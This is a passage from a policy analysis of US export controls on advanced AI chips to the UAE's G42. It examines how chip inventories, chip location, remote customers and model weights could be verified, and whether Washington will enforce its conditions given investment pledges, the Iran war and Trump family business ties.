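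A leak through a shareholder might never come to light, because an executive could describe a lab's plans in conversation and neither the investor nor the lab would want to publicise it. The known cases of AI secrets going to China involve people with much better access than a shareholder has. In the best-known case, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying files about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese companies. Gulf funds with small stakes and no board seats at the labs would have had little such information to pass on.

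## Can the conditions be checked?

Some kinds of leak from the Gulf would be easier to notice than others. The US technical conditions mostly amount to three promises, and breaking each one would leave different evidence.

| Promise | What would break it | What evidence it would leave | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips stay where the exporter sent them | Someone moves servers to another site or sells them | Missing serial numbers, or chips that answer from the wrong place | Anyone who can enter the building with a list of what should be there |
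| Barred users do not compute on them | A Chinese company, for example, rents time directly or through another firm | Customer files, payments and records of computing jobs | The operator, and anyone it shows its records to |
| Model weights do not leave | Someone copies the files | Perhaps a log entry or an unusual flow of data, but nothing goes missing | The operator and the model's developer |

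US officials could check the promise about hardware fairly well if they had enough staff and access to the sites. Checking the other two promises depends much more on the operator.

### Counting the chips

A US exporter has to file shipment details electronically before the goods leave, so the government has a record of what went to the UAE and who was due to receive it. Officials can compare the filing with the invoice, the air waybill and the receiving warehouse's log. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates these checks as weak on their own, because a smuggler can forge documents. The checks should work better for G42 than for most buyers, since it orders in bulk and probably uses few middlemen.

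Delivery records don't show what is in a data centre today. BIS's Validated End User programme requires data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Its ordinary record-keeping rules don't require these logs, and BIS didn't add that requirement when it exempted G42 from licensing in July 2026. The gap between deliveries and current inventory is probably small so far, because G42's first deliveries under the 2025 framework arrived only this year.

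Someone has to visit a site to confirm what is there now. BIS has an export control officer at the US consulate in Dubai. According to the U.S. Commerce Department's *United Arab Emirates Country Commercial Guide*, BIS officials visit foreign companies before or after a shipment to confirm that the buyer is genuine and is using the goods as it said it would. They can visit after delivery even if the goods needed no licence, so G42's exemption does not rule out a visit. If a company blocks a visit, BIS may scrutinise its later licence applications more closely. BIS may also put the company on the Entity List or on the Unverified List, which names companies that BIS could not verify.

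American officials can't force their way into a site in Abu Dhabi, however, and the officer in Dubai also has to watch one of the world's busiest re-export hubs. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had seven such officers covering 43 countries. Its current head has said that enforcement is understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this would be enough. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the inspections, though no accreditation scheme exists yet.

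#### How many chips would an inspector need to check?

An inspector can detect missing chips by checking a random sample of the chips a site should hold. Suppose the site should hold 100,000 chips and 1% are missing. Each randomly picked chip then has a 99% chance of being there, so the chance that 300 of them are all there is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Checking 300 chips therefore gives the inspector about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 0.1% were missing, the inspector would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

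The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site. If 1% were missing, 300 checks would work about as well for a million chips. At five minutes a check, one person could do 300 in 25 hours, but 3,000 would take more than six working weeks. If G42 let inspectors in, BIS could do 300 checks several times a year with its present staff.

The chips in the sample have to be chosen individually at random. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so 1,000 missing chips might mean 14 racks out of about 1,400. If an inspector saved time by reading every serial number in four racks, that would cover nearly 300 chips but give only about a 4% chance of picking one of the 14. The inspector also has to test that the machines work. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that smugglers prepared dummy servers with copied labels for an inspection.

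Missing chips don't prove theft, because chips break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which had to replace about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, so less than three months of breakages could account for 100 missing chips. The inspector would need to see the repair log and preferably the broken chips.

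The smaller theft also matters less, because a hundred chips would add very little to China's computing power. Even 1,000 GB300s have only about as much computing power as 2,500 H100s, while smugglers moved 10,000 chips to China in 2024 by the lowest estimate. A few hundred random checks, repeated through the year, should catch the thefts that matter most.

BIS could also do some checks without entering the site. Avellar and Grunewald propose that it pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. They suggest starting in places with a high risk of diversion, such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

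All these methods require a record of which chips should exist and where. Avellar and Grunewald point to Iraq, where international nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons programme. The same could happen in the UAE if G42 spread its chips over many sites and inspectors knew about only some of those sites.

Electricity use could help find an undeclared site. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that infrared images can reveal a data centre by its heat. Power readings are much less useful for detecting a small theft. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a 100-megawatt data centre holds 35,000 GB300s. At that rate, a site with 100,000 would use about 286 megawatts, and losing 1,000 chips would reduce that by only about 3 megawatts.

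#### Asking a chip where it is

A chip can also help prove its location. Each advanced AI chip contains a secret key that identifies it. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures how long the reply took. A signal in optical fibre can travel about 100 km and back in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds came from no more than about 500 km away.

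This method should be good at distinguishing the UAE from China. Beijing is nearly 6,000 km from Abu Dhabi, so a chip there would need about 60 milliseconds to respond to a server in Abu Dhabi. The method is much worse at distinguishing between buildings within the UAE. Moving a chip from Abu Dhabi to Dubai, about 130 km away, would add little more than a millisecond, and ordinary network delays can vary by more than that. The method might therefore miss a server moved to a Chinese-run data centre in Dubai.

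Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the trusted servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Researchers have already made a basic version work on H100s. Nvidia is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation G42 is buying. The method only works once a chip is connected to a network, so it can't detect a theft from a ship or a warehouse.

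An operator that wanted to cheat could also interfere with the measurements. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, point out that Nvidia's tracking service is optional and the operator installs the software, so the operator can remove it. They propose building a mobile-network radio into the chip's package so that replies bypass the operator's computers. They have tested the idea only in simulation.

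The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would make the Commerce Department require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. It was still before Congress in April, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), and had not become law when Avellar and Grunewald wrote about it in late summer. If enacted, it would presumably apply to G42's new chips even though they need no licence, restoring some of the oversight BIS gave up in July.

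*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, warns that this kind of tracking carries a commercial risk, because buyers in the Middle East and elsewhere may look for suppliers with less American oversight built into their chips. China summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. CSIS's warning applies less to a large campus in Abu Dhabi, because no other country could supply enough chips for it and G42 has offered to verify where its chips are.

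The biggest gap is remote access, which inspectors could not detect by counting chips or checking their location. Even if they matched all 100,000 serial numbers and confirmed that every chip was in Abu Dhabi, a Chinese company could still be renting all of them remotely.

### Finding out who uses the chips

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the best chips. Operators already have some of the information needed to prevent it, because they have to know whom to bill.

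A basic identity check collects a customer's name, address and registration. Avellar and Grunewald want a stricter check for high-risk customers that would also cover the customer's owners and directors, where it operates and what it plans to do with the chips. Software would then compare the names with US restricted lists and search company records for hidden links. The stricter check works best before the customer signs a contract. It doesn't show what the customer does afterwards, and it can miss a Chinese owner if the company records are incomplete.

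Records of computing jobs fill in some of what identity checks miss. An operator can estimate how much computing a customer did without reading any of its data:

*total operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed used × time*

An auditor could use billing records to estimate how much computing a customer has done. For example, a customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and runs them at 40% of each chip's peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^24 operations. That is about a tenth of the 10^25 operations of training above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

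Operators can also estimate what kind of work a customer is doing. Ansari reports that software trained on power use, network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But the test assumed honest users, and nobody has systematically tested the software on users who disguise their work. A customer could also split a large job among several cloud companies, each of which would see only a small part.

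Job records don't show who ultimately benefits from the work. If a Dubai trading company suddenly rented 5,000 chips for two months, an investigator could see from the job records that the rental was odd, but would need the identity file to find out who owned the company. The operator has both kinds of record, and they are much more useful together.

#### What the law bars

On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance on foreign units of Chinese companies. Under BIS's enforcement policy, as summarised in the July Federal Register notice, a company needs a licence to receive advanced chips, wherever it is located, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. TNW reports that US officials had worried that Chinese firms were buying Blackwell servers through overseas subsidiaries.

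Under this policy, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai can't simply buy a server that its parent couldn't. But a subsidiary that only rents time on G42's servers receives no chips, so it needs no licence.

Until July 2026, the limits on Chinese customers in the UAE came mainly from export licences. Just Security points out that those limits disappear when no licence is needed. Avellar and Grunewald note that, as of that month, the export regulations did not directly cover cloud access. BIS's licensing rule of 19 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, probably narrows this gap for G42, but it regulates the supply of chips to data centres, not each customer's use of them.

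The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the use directly. The House and the Senate each had a version, and Avellar and Grunewald described the bill as still under consideration in the summer of 2026. Its effect in the Gulf is less clear because descriptions of its scope differ. Avellar and Grunewald say it covers remote access to advanced computing in general, while the Institute for Security and Technology says it covers foreign access to computers in the United States. If the narrower description is right, the act would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Abu Dhabi.

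Another restriction applies to people rather than machines. BIS says Americans and American companies may need a licence to help train an AI model if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for a Chinese organisation. This restriction already covers Microsoft's work in Abu Dhabi. It might also cover G42 if it became a US company, depending on how it did so.

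A new law would make it easier to punish an operator that served a barred customer, but US officials would still need to see the operator's records to discover the violation. G42 says it is building a way to give officials that access.

### G42's monitoring system

G42 plans to run its advanced American chips inside what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security controls for its data centres. G42 says these include guarded access, staff screening, continuous logging and barriers between systems, in line with a US government catalogue of security controls. Semafor reported in October 2025 that G42 did not allow Chinese nationals to work at its data centres. It also reported that G42's sensors could detect changes in computing load that might mean a customer was building a very large model.

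These controls let G42 monitor its customers. In February 2026 it also announced a "common operating picture", which is supposed to let US officials monitor G42 itself by showing where the American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 also plans to track use down to the token, a word or fragment of a word that a language model processes.

G42 would run the system on its own infrastructure. The public descriptions don't specify whether US officials would see the original records or a summary, whether they could search them, or which agency would monitor it. If BIS had to do the monitoring, it would need analysts as well as inspectors.

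Accounts of how far the project has got also differ. One of the earliest comes from Presight, a company in the G42 group.

| When | Who | How they described it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Presight | Already developed through US–UAE collaboration, and a basis for the chip licences |
| February 2026 | G42 | A framework it intended "to develop and implement" |
| February 2026 | Jacob Helberg, US under secretary of state | A voluntary pilot that "could allow" US officials full transparency |
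| August–September 2026 | Avellar and Grunewald | Under development |
| After the July 2026 rule | UAE Embassy | A pilot that already gives US partners real-time visibility |

Presight may have used the phrase to mean a shared understanding between the governments rather than software. The other accounts would be consistent if G42 were testing a partial version. No US official appears to have said publicly that the system is working, and G42 promised "rigorous safeguards" in its statement on the July rule but did not mention the system. The embassy's claim of real-time visibility therefore remains unconfirmed.

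The emphasis on cryptography can also make the system sound more reliable than it is. A digital signature can prove that nobody has altered a record since G42's system made it, but not that the record was true or that the system recorded every job. If G42 registered a customer under the name of a front company, the record would still have a valid signature.

#### Who designed it

Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, argues that verification should be "engineered directly into the compute layer." He has also said that the UAE's new export status will strengthen AI security and called some commentary on it inaccurate, according to Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*. There is a good case for built-in monitoring, because software that logs every job can detect things that an officer who visits twice a year would miss.

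An obvious objection is that G42 helped design the system meant to detect its own violations. Presight says that G42 "pioneered" the security framework and that the framework was approved under Commerce Department guidelines. TNW describes the monitoring as built to Washington's specification, while Combs quotes Helberg as calling it voluntary. These accounts could all be true if G42 proposed a design and US officials then revised and approved it. But G42 says the UAE government also guided the framework, and the UAE's national security adviser is G42's chairman.

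Companies normally build their own controls. Banks, for example, design the software that screens their accounts for money laundering, and regulators then test it. G42 also knows its computers better than BIS does. G42's role in designing the system would matter much less if outsiders could test the system without G42 choosing what they saw.

BIS could have a test customer with a concealed Chinese owner try to rent chips from G42, to see whether G42 detects the owner. An auditor could copy the logs directly from a random sample of servers and compare them with G42's bills and electricity use. There is no public sign that anyone has run either test.

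A more serious weakness is that the system is voluntary. G42 would not break the July rule if it stopped sharing data about chips it had bought without a licence. Chips it bought under the November 2025 licence may come with stronger duties. A month before that approval, Chavez wrote that licences for the UAE and Saudi Arabia were expected to require logging and audits and give US officials a right to inspect. Humain does not appear to have announced a monitoring system like G42's, but it still needs licences, so BIS can make inspections a condition of each new order.

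### Detecting a copied model

Theft of model weights is the hardest breach to detect because the original stays in place. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte each, so it would fit on a portable drive. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a copy could leave the building in less than 15 minutes. If the operator capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, the transfer would take more than nine days, which would give security staff time to notice.

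US officials may not know which models are in the UAE. Shipping chips creates an export filing, but a developer can send model weights to Abu Dhabi over the internet without one. The Biden administration's controls on exporting weights ended with the diffusion rule, so developers no longer have to submit a licence application that would alert BIS to the transfer.

The protection of the weights therefore depends heavily on who runs the machines.

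| | Site run by a US cloud company, such as Microsoft | Site run by G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the building | G42, where Microsoft uses its data centres | G42 |
| Who administers the machines that hold the weights | Microsoft | G42, unless the model's developer runs them itself |
| Who has the access logs | Microsoft | G42, and perhaps the developer |
| Known security commitments | Export licence conditions and the assurance agreement | G42's own framework, and secret licence conditions for some chips |
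| Whom US investigators would question first | An American company with most of its staff in the United States | An Emirati company whose chairman is a senior official |

A site run by an American company may still be insecure. CSIS researchers toured a data centre used by G42 and Microsoft in late 2024. The companies told them that the site's controls matched normal US commercial standards, and the researchers found nothing to contradict this. But they questioned whether commercial security, in either the UAE or the United States, would be enough to stop a government's spies.

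The bigger difference is who could investigate a theft. If someone copied a model from Microsoft's machines, Microsoft could search its own logs, and US investigators could demand them in an American court. If G42 ran the machines, the developer would have to rely on G42's logs unless it had kept its own.

G42 has taken sensible precautions against outsiders. Semafor reports that G42 uses only Western hardware and keeps its computing systems physically separate from cameras and cooling equipment, which hackers might otherwise use to get in. These measures would do less to stop an administrator at G42, or someone acting on an order from its chairman.

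Stargate UAE will probably fall between the two arrangements, with G42 running the building and American companies operating the AI systems. If only OpenAI's staff could unlock the machines that held its models, G42's control of the building would matter much less. Recent Nvidia chips also have a "confidential computing" mode, meant to hide a running model from whoever operates the machine. Neither company appears to have said whether OpenAI will use it in Abu Dhabi.

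OpenAI has a strong reason to insist that its model weights are well protected, because its models are among its most valuable assets. The incentives differ for remote access, where an operator may earn money by not checking a customer closely. But a developer that discovered a theft might prefer not to disclose it, and Just Security argues that the US government now has less visibility in the Gulf and less legal authority to investigate there.

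Developers could avoid much of the problem by keeping their newest models at home. The round trip from Abu Dhabi to a data centre in Virginia takes only about a tenth of a second, which a chatbot user would hardly notice. This would not suit customers such as Emirati banks and ministries that want their data to stay in the country, but developers could serve them there with older models, whose theft would do less damage.

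## Will Washington hold to its conditions?

A few weeks after the May 2025 framework, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips if approved American companies operated both the data centre and the cloud connected to it (NDTV, *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE*, 2025, reprinted from Bloomberg). Within six months, his department had approved chips for G42 itself. Since July 2026, G42 has not needed a licence or an American operator.

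The State Department set a looser condition after a US-UAE meeting on 26 March 2026. It promised the UAE continued access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance," according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The July rule did not require G42 to demonstrate anything about the chips it buys without a licence.

Washington has also held firm at times. G42 waited a year between the framework and its first delivery, and the Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips when the company had reportedly expected 100,000 a year. Officials clearly enforce some conditions, so it matters which ones they enforce and what leads them to relent.

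### How much of the $1.4 trillion has arrived?

The UAE has promised the United States $1.4 trillion over ten years, an average of $140 billion a year, or about a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) presents the deals announced during the president's visit that May as speeding up the pledge. As of October 2025, the UAE had not broken the $1.4 trillion down into specific projects, NDTV reported.

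There is no independent count of what the UAE has spent. In June 2026 Lutnick and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, reviewed a progress report that put the UAE "significantly ahead of its first-year investment targets," according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026). The embassy published neither the targets nor the total spent.

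The only public count comes from a business lobby, the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council. Its *Delivering on Promises* reports more than $100 billion in "investments, purchases, and deals" announced in the year after the visit. Semafor's *UAE delivers on US investment pledge* notes that the pledge covers procurement as well as investment, so purchases can count toward it.

The council does not explain which deals make up its total. Its highlights include $65.5 billion of Boeing orders from three Emirati airlines, which support American factories but build no data centres. They also include $60 billion of oil and gas production in the UAE with American companies, and Microsoft's $15.2 billion plan for the UAE, which would send American money to the UAE. The $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers is also listed, although MGX was only one of the buyers.

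Even if all $100 billion counted, it would be less than the $140 billion average. Both claims could be true if the first-year target was low, or if the governments count deals the council left out. But announced deals are not the same as money spent. An airline, for example, may take ten years to pay for its planes.

#### Did the chips wait for the money?

Washington has held to its conditions at least once. An official told Bloomberg that the October 2025 licences for Oracle and other American companies came after the UAE had made concrete plans for a matching amount of US investment, but would not give the value of the chips or the investment. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department also pressed the UAE to fulfil its pledges before approving chips for G42 that November.

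Public accounts differ on what the UAE has to match. Bloomberg described a dollar of investment for each dollar of chips, while the White House described US data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Under Bloomberg's version, the UAE could comply by buying shares in an American company, without adding any computing capacity.

By July 2026, Washington apparently required only a promise of investment. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) notes that the UAE had "reaffirmed" its commitment to matching investments, but gives no figure for what it had invested. While G42 needed licences, officials could hold up its next shipment if the money was late, but they can no longer do that.

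An investment condition also does nothing to keep chips away from China. When the planned allowance rose from about 100,000 chips a year to 500,000 in 2025, some Trump administration officials similarly complained that the United States had received too little in return, particularly on China, and that the agreement lacked detailed security terms.

The pledge can even work against security reviews, because the Commerce Department may want to count toward it an Emirati purchase that CFIUS ought to examine. The council's list includes the purchase of 50.1% of Alpha Wave Global by a company backed by International Holding Company, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. Alpha Wave's funds were large shareholders in Cerebras, so the deal tied the chipmaker more closely to his businesses. A CFIUS official who objected to a deal like this would be slowing an investment that the White House had asked for.

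### The war with Iran

BIS cited Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began in early 2026, as a reason for the July upgrade. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon and other officials approached the White House after the campaign started, according to a summary in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*. They pointed to India, which became a major US defence partner in 2016 and later received better trade terms.

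The UAE might have received some kind of export upgrade even without the war. India, a reasonable precedent, joined the same favoured export group in 2018, about two years after becoming a defence partner. The UAE became a defence partner in September 2024 and got its upgrade 22 months later. Unlike India's, the UAE's upgrade came with a deadline for its leading AI company to become American.

But helping in a war doesn't show that G42 can protect a data centre, as Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal. The war also makes it harder for Washington to punish a breach. If investigators found that G42 had served a barred Chinese customer, the officials who decide which companies stay on the approved list would have to weigh the breach against the UAE's help with Iran.

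#### Data centres as targets

Iran's first targets included data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still down when Just Security published its analysis in the summer. By then, Iranian missiles had hit the company's Bahrain sites again after a ceasefire collapsed. Iran had also threatened Stargate UAE.

The attacks weaken the commercial case for building in the Gulf. Before the war, it took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE, compared with two years in the United States. An analysis in Just Security assumed that the war would add six months to construction, raise building costs other than computers by 10%, and require insurance costing 0.5% of the investment each year. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. For the $30 billion Stargate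 site, insurance alone would cost about $150 million a year.

Staff may also be harder to find. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there, and people who moved to the country for work can leave more easily than those who grew up in it.

The attacks give Washington a reason to limit how much American computing depends on the Gulf, even if no chip ever reaches China. A company that runs its main service in Abu Dhabi needs spare capacity elsewhere, and buying it uses up much of the saving from cheap Gulf energy. The July rule leaves this decision to the companies.

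A strike could also make it harder to check where the chips are. If a missile destroyed a hall that was supposed to hold 20,000 chips, an inspector might be unable to tell from the wreckage whether all 20,000 had been there, and an operator could blame earlier losses on the attack. Frequent inventories, with copies of the records kept outside the country, would mostly solve this.

### World Liberty Financial and Binance

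World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that Donald Trump and his sons launched in September 2024. Their co-founders were Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company tied to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for half a billion dollars, the Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026.

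Senate Banking Democrats, citing press reports, say the first payments included at least $187 million to Trump family entities and $31 million to the Witkoff family. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, then joined World Liberty's board. Another G42 executive became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser and kept his job at G42.

In May 2025, World Liberty announced a further deal, in which MGX would use World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed sum, in this case one dollar. The issuer receives a dollar for each token, invests it in safe assets such as government bonds, and keeps the interest for as long as the token exists.

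World Liberty's gain was therefore the interest it could earn on the $2 billion until Binance cashed in the tokens, not the $2 billion itself. At 4% a year, the interest would be $80 million, and Bloomberg calculated that about $30 million of it would go to the Trump family. Binance still held the tokens in July 2025. MGX could have paid in ordinary dollars, in which case World Liberty would have earned nothing.

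#### The Senate Democrats' list

The Senate Banking Democrats' report of June 2026 lists ten developments since the World Liberty purchase that benefited the UAE. As the committee's minority, the Democrats could not issue subpoenas on their own, and their staff relied mostly on newspaper reports. The right-hand column below adds facts that point to other explanations, or at least complicate the Democrats' argument.

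| Date | What happened | What else is known |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | CFIUS cleared G42's investment in Cerebras | G42 had given up its voting rights |
| 8 May 2025 | The Treasury announced its Known Investor pilot | Investors from other partner countries can also apply |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department withdrew the diffusion rule | This removed limits on dozens of countries |
| 13 May 2025 | The State Department approved a $1.4 billion arms sale | The UAE had been a major defence partner since 2024 |
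| 14 May 2025 | News came out of a preliminary deal for 500,000 chips a year | American companies were to get 80% of them |
| 29 May 2025 | The US securities regulator dropped its case against Binance | It had dropped its case against Coinbase, a rival exchange, in February |
| 22 October 2025 | Trump pardoned Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao | Trump had pardoned the founders of BitMEX, another exchange, in March |
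| 19 November 2025 | The Commerce Department approved chips for G42 | Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same number |
| 22 January 2026 | MGX took 15% of TikTok's US business | Oracle and Silver Lake took 15% each |
| 23 February 2026 | G42 announced a monitoring system as part of a State Department programme | The system is meant to increase US oversight |

The TikTok entry may be stronger than the Democrats made it out to be. Bloomberg Government's *Oracle, Silver Lake, MGX Weigh 45% TikTok Stake, Board Seats* (2025) cites a person familiar with the talks as saying that the administration had encouraged MGX to join the buyers. The February 2026 entry is the weakest because it was an announcement by G42, not a US decision.

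#### The administration's reply

The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state, gave a fuller answer when Democrats raised World Liberty at his February 2026 hearing. According to TNW, he said the question assumed that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had. He said this was untrue because the United States wants to export AI chips.

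Helberg's answer explains why the administration would sell chips to the UAE, but not why it chose the terms it did. A government that wants to export chips can still require inspections and limit quantities. The World Liberty deal, if it had any influence, may have affected how strict the conditions were.

But the sequence of events doesn't prove an exchange. The Democrats began with a payment and then collected later decisions that helped the UAE. They left out disappointments, such as the October 2025 chip licences that excluded G42. An administration makes thousands of decisions in a year and a half, and someone could compile a similar list for many friendly governments that never invested in World Liberty.

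Saudi Arabia is a rough comparison. Humain got the same chip approval as G42 on the same day, and no Saudi stake in World Liberty is publicly known, so the approval probably did not require one. Only the UAE got licence-free access in July 2026. The World Liberty money could explain the difference, but so could Emirati help in the war, or G42's greater concessions on Huawei and monitoring.

To prove an exchange, investigators would need something like a message linking the payment to a decision, or an official's testimony that the White House told them to approve one. The Democrats don't claim to have either, and write that the decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. TNW notes that nobody has found that any of the parties acted improperly.

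A conflict of interest can weaken enforcement even if no one made a bargain. A BIS official who suspected G42 of a violation would know that G42's chief executive had joined the board of the president's family company. She might reasonably worry that opening a case would hurt her career. If she found nothing wrong, critics would have reason to doubt her conclusion, so the connection also hurts G42 if it is keeping its promises.

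### Will G42 become American?

G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to become US companies. Emirati officials have reportedly indicated that American investors will own most of G42, which would go further than the July rule requires. G42 welcomed its new status in July without mentioning any change of ownership.

In early September, Bloomberg reported that G42 had held exploratory talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors. Two days later it reported that G42 was considering selling a majority stake to American companies. In *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital*, Valecha (2026) considers the plans to be at an early stage. According to TNW's summary, G42 could instead set up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment. In early December, four months before the deadline, there was still no public sign of a buyer, price or chosen structure.

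#### What American owners could change

American ownership could change who controls G42, depending on the terms of the sale. Whoever holds most of the votes can normally choose the directors, who can replace the chief executive or refuse an order from the chairman. But Sheikh Tahnoon could sell most of the shares and keep special voting rights, as Anthropic's founders have done. Control would also depend on the number of buyers, since one American company with 51% could overrule him, while eleven funds with 5% each would first have to agree among themselves.

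TNW points out that G42's existing American shareholders have not been enough for Washington. A sale to more investors who mainly want a return might meet the "owned" condition without changing how G42 runs its data centres.

American ownership would give investigators more access to records. A US court can order a parent company to hand over documents that its foreign subsidiary holds, and prosecutors can charge executives who live in the United States. But G42's Emirati subsidiary would still have to obey Emirati law, and the two governments could give it conflicting orders.

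Even under American ownership, the servers would stay in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati police could enter the building and Iran could attack it. If the UAE seized the site from an American company, it would do more damage to its diplomatic relations than if it took over an Emirati one. That might deter the UAE from seizing the site, but it could not physically prevent a seizure.

A new US company would probably be the easiest option for G42 and the least useful for Washington. Core42 already runs computing clusters in four US states, so G42 could plausibly build an American headquarters around them. Unless the new company also owned the Abu Dhabi chips and had managers independent of Sheikh Tahnoon, it would have little practical effect on security.

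#### The April deadline

The TikTok case is a discouraging precedent. Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the US business by January 2025 or face a ban. President Trump postponed enforcement several times, and the sale closed a year late. BIS could extend G42's approval even more easily, because it set the date itself and needs only to publish a notice.

However, this condition should be easier to enforce than most because the penalty is mild. If the approval lapsed, G42 would keep its chips and apply for a licence for any new ones, as Humain does. Its rented capacity would stay open to American customers. The Emirati government could still buy chips for its own agencies, though its exemption does not extend to contractors.

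An extension with no change in ownership would therefore suggest that Washington was unwilling to enforce even a condition it would lose little by enforcing. A short extension to finish a signed sale would be much weaker evidence of this.

### Leverage after delivery

Supporters of the deals argue that Washington keeps its influence after the chips arrive, because the UAE will always need something else from American companies. How much influence it keeps depends on what it withholds.

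| What Washington could cut off | When the UAE would feel it | Cost to American companies |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | At once for planned sites, after several years for existing ones | Lost sales, and less capacity for customers such as OpenAI |
| Spare parts | Very slowly | Small |
| Software updates | Gradually, as new models need newer software | Small at first, though other buyers might become wary |
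| Cloud services | Within days | Microsoft and others would lose large customers |
| American customers for G42's data centres | As soon as they left | They would have to find computing power elsewhere |

A ban on spare parts would achieve little by itself. Chips break so rarely that a site would probably lose less than 2% of them in three years. Software already on the machines would normally keep running without updates. Nvidia has said that its chips contain no kill switch, so Washington could not simply turn them off.

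Refusing new chips is a much stronger threat, mainly because the UAE has built so little of what it wants. The first 200 megawatts are 4% of the planned 5-gigawatt campus. A cut-off in 2027 would leave that capacity running but stop most of the rest. The chips G42 installed in 2026 would remain useful until about 2029 to 2031, so the threat would be weaker if the UAE were content with what it had.

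The UAE has no obvious way around such a ban. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* describes the country as going "all-in on US-made chips," with American customers using or reselling G42's computing power. G42 is also getting chips from AMD and already works with Cerebras. That strengthens its bargaining position with Nvidia, but all three suppliers are subject to US law.

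The UAE depends on American weapons too. In March 2026 the United States approved missile defence equipment for the country worth an estimated $4.5 billion, and counter-drone systems worth $2.1 billion. Threatening to withhold these during Iranian attacks would put strong pressure on the UAE, but it would also endanger civilians and any Americans nearby. No administration is likely to do that because an unauthorized customer was renting chips.

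The main weakness in the leverage argument is that Washington's strongest penalties are too severe for ordinary violations, such as a late report or a careless customer check. Under a licensing system, BIS can impose smaller penalties by, for example, delaying one shipment for a month or adding an inspection to the next licence. The July rule took away those options for G42's purchases. BIS can now only warn G42 or remove it from the approved list, which would end its licence-free purchases and also hurt OpenAI and Nvidia. The threat of removal would probably be believable if thousands of chips disappeared, but not if G42 stopped sharing some of its data.

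#### What the UAE could hold back

The UAE's most obvious leverage is money it has promised but not yet spent. If all of the council's $100 billion counted toward the pledge, about 93% would remain. MGX could also refuse to join an AI company's next funding round, and the government could delay data centre projects and aircraft orders or restrict military cooperation during the war.

Money the UAE has already invested gives Washington leverage. Once MGX owns a data centre in Texas, the US government can freeze the asset or restrict what MGX does with it. Each side's leverage comes mostly from what it hasn't yet handed over, so the UAE would lose some by investing faster, as Washington does by shipping chips faster.

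The UAE can find other investments more easily than other chips. Just Security notes that MGX recently put more money into a data centre in the Paris area built around the French AI developer Mistral. American AI companies can also find other investors, as Anthropic did with its public offering.

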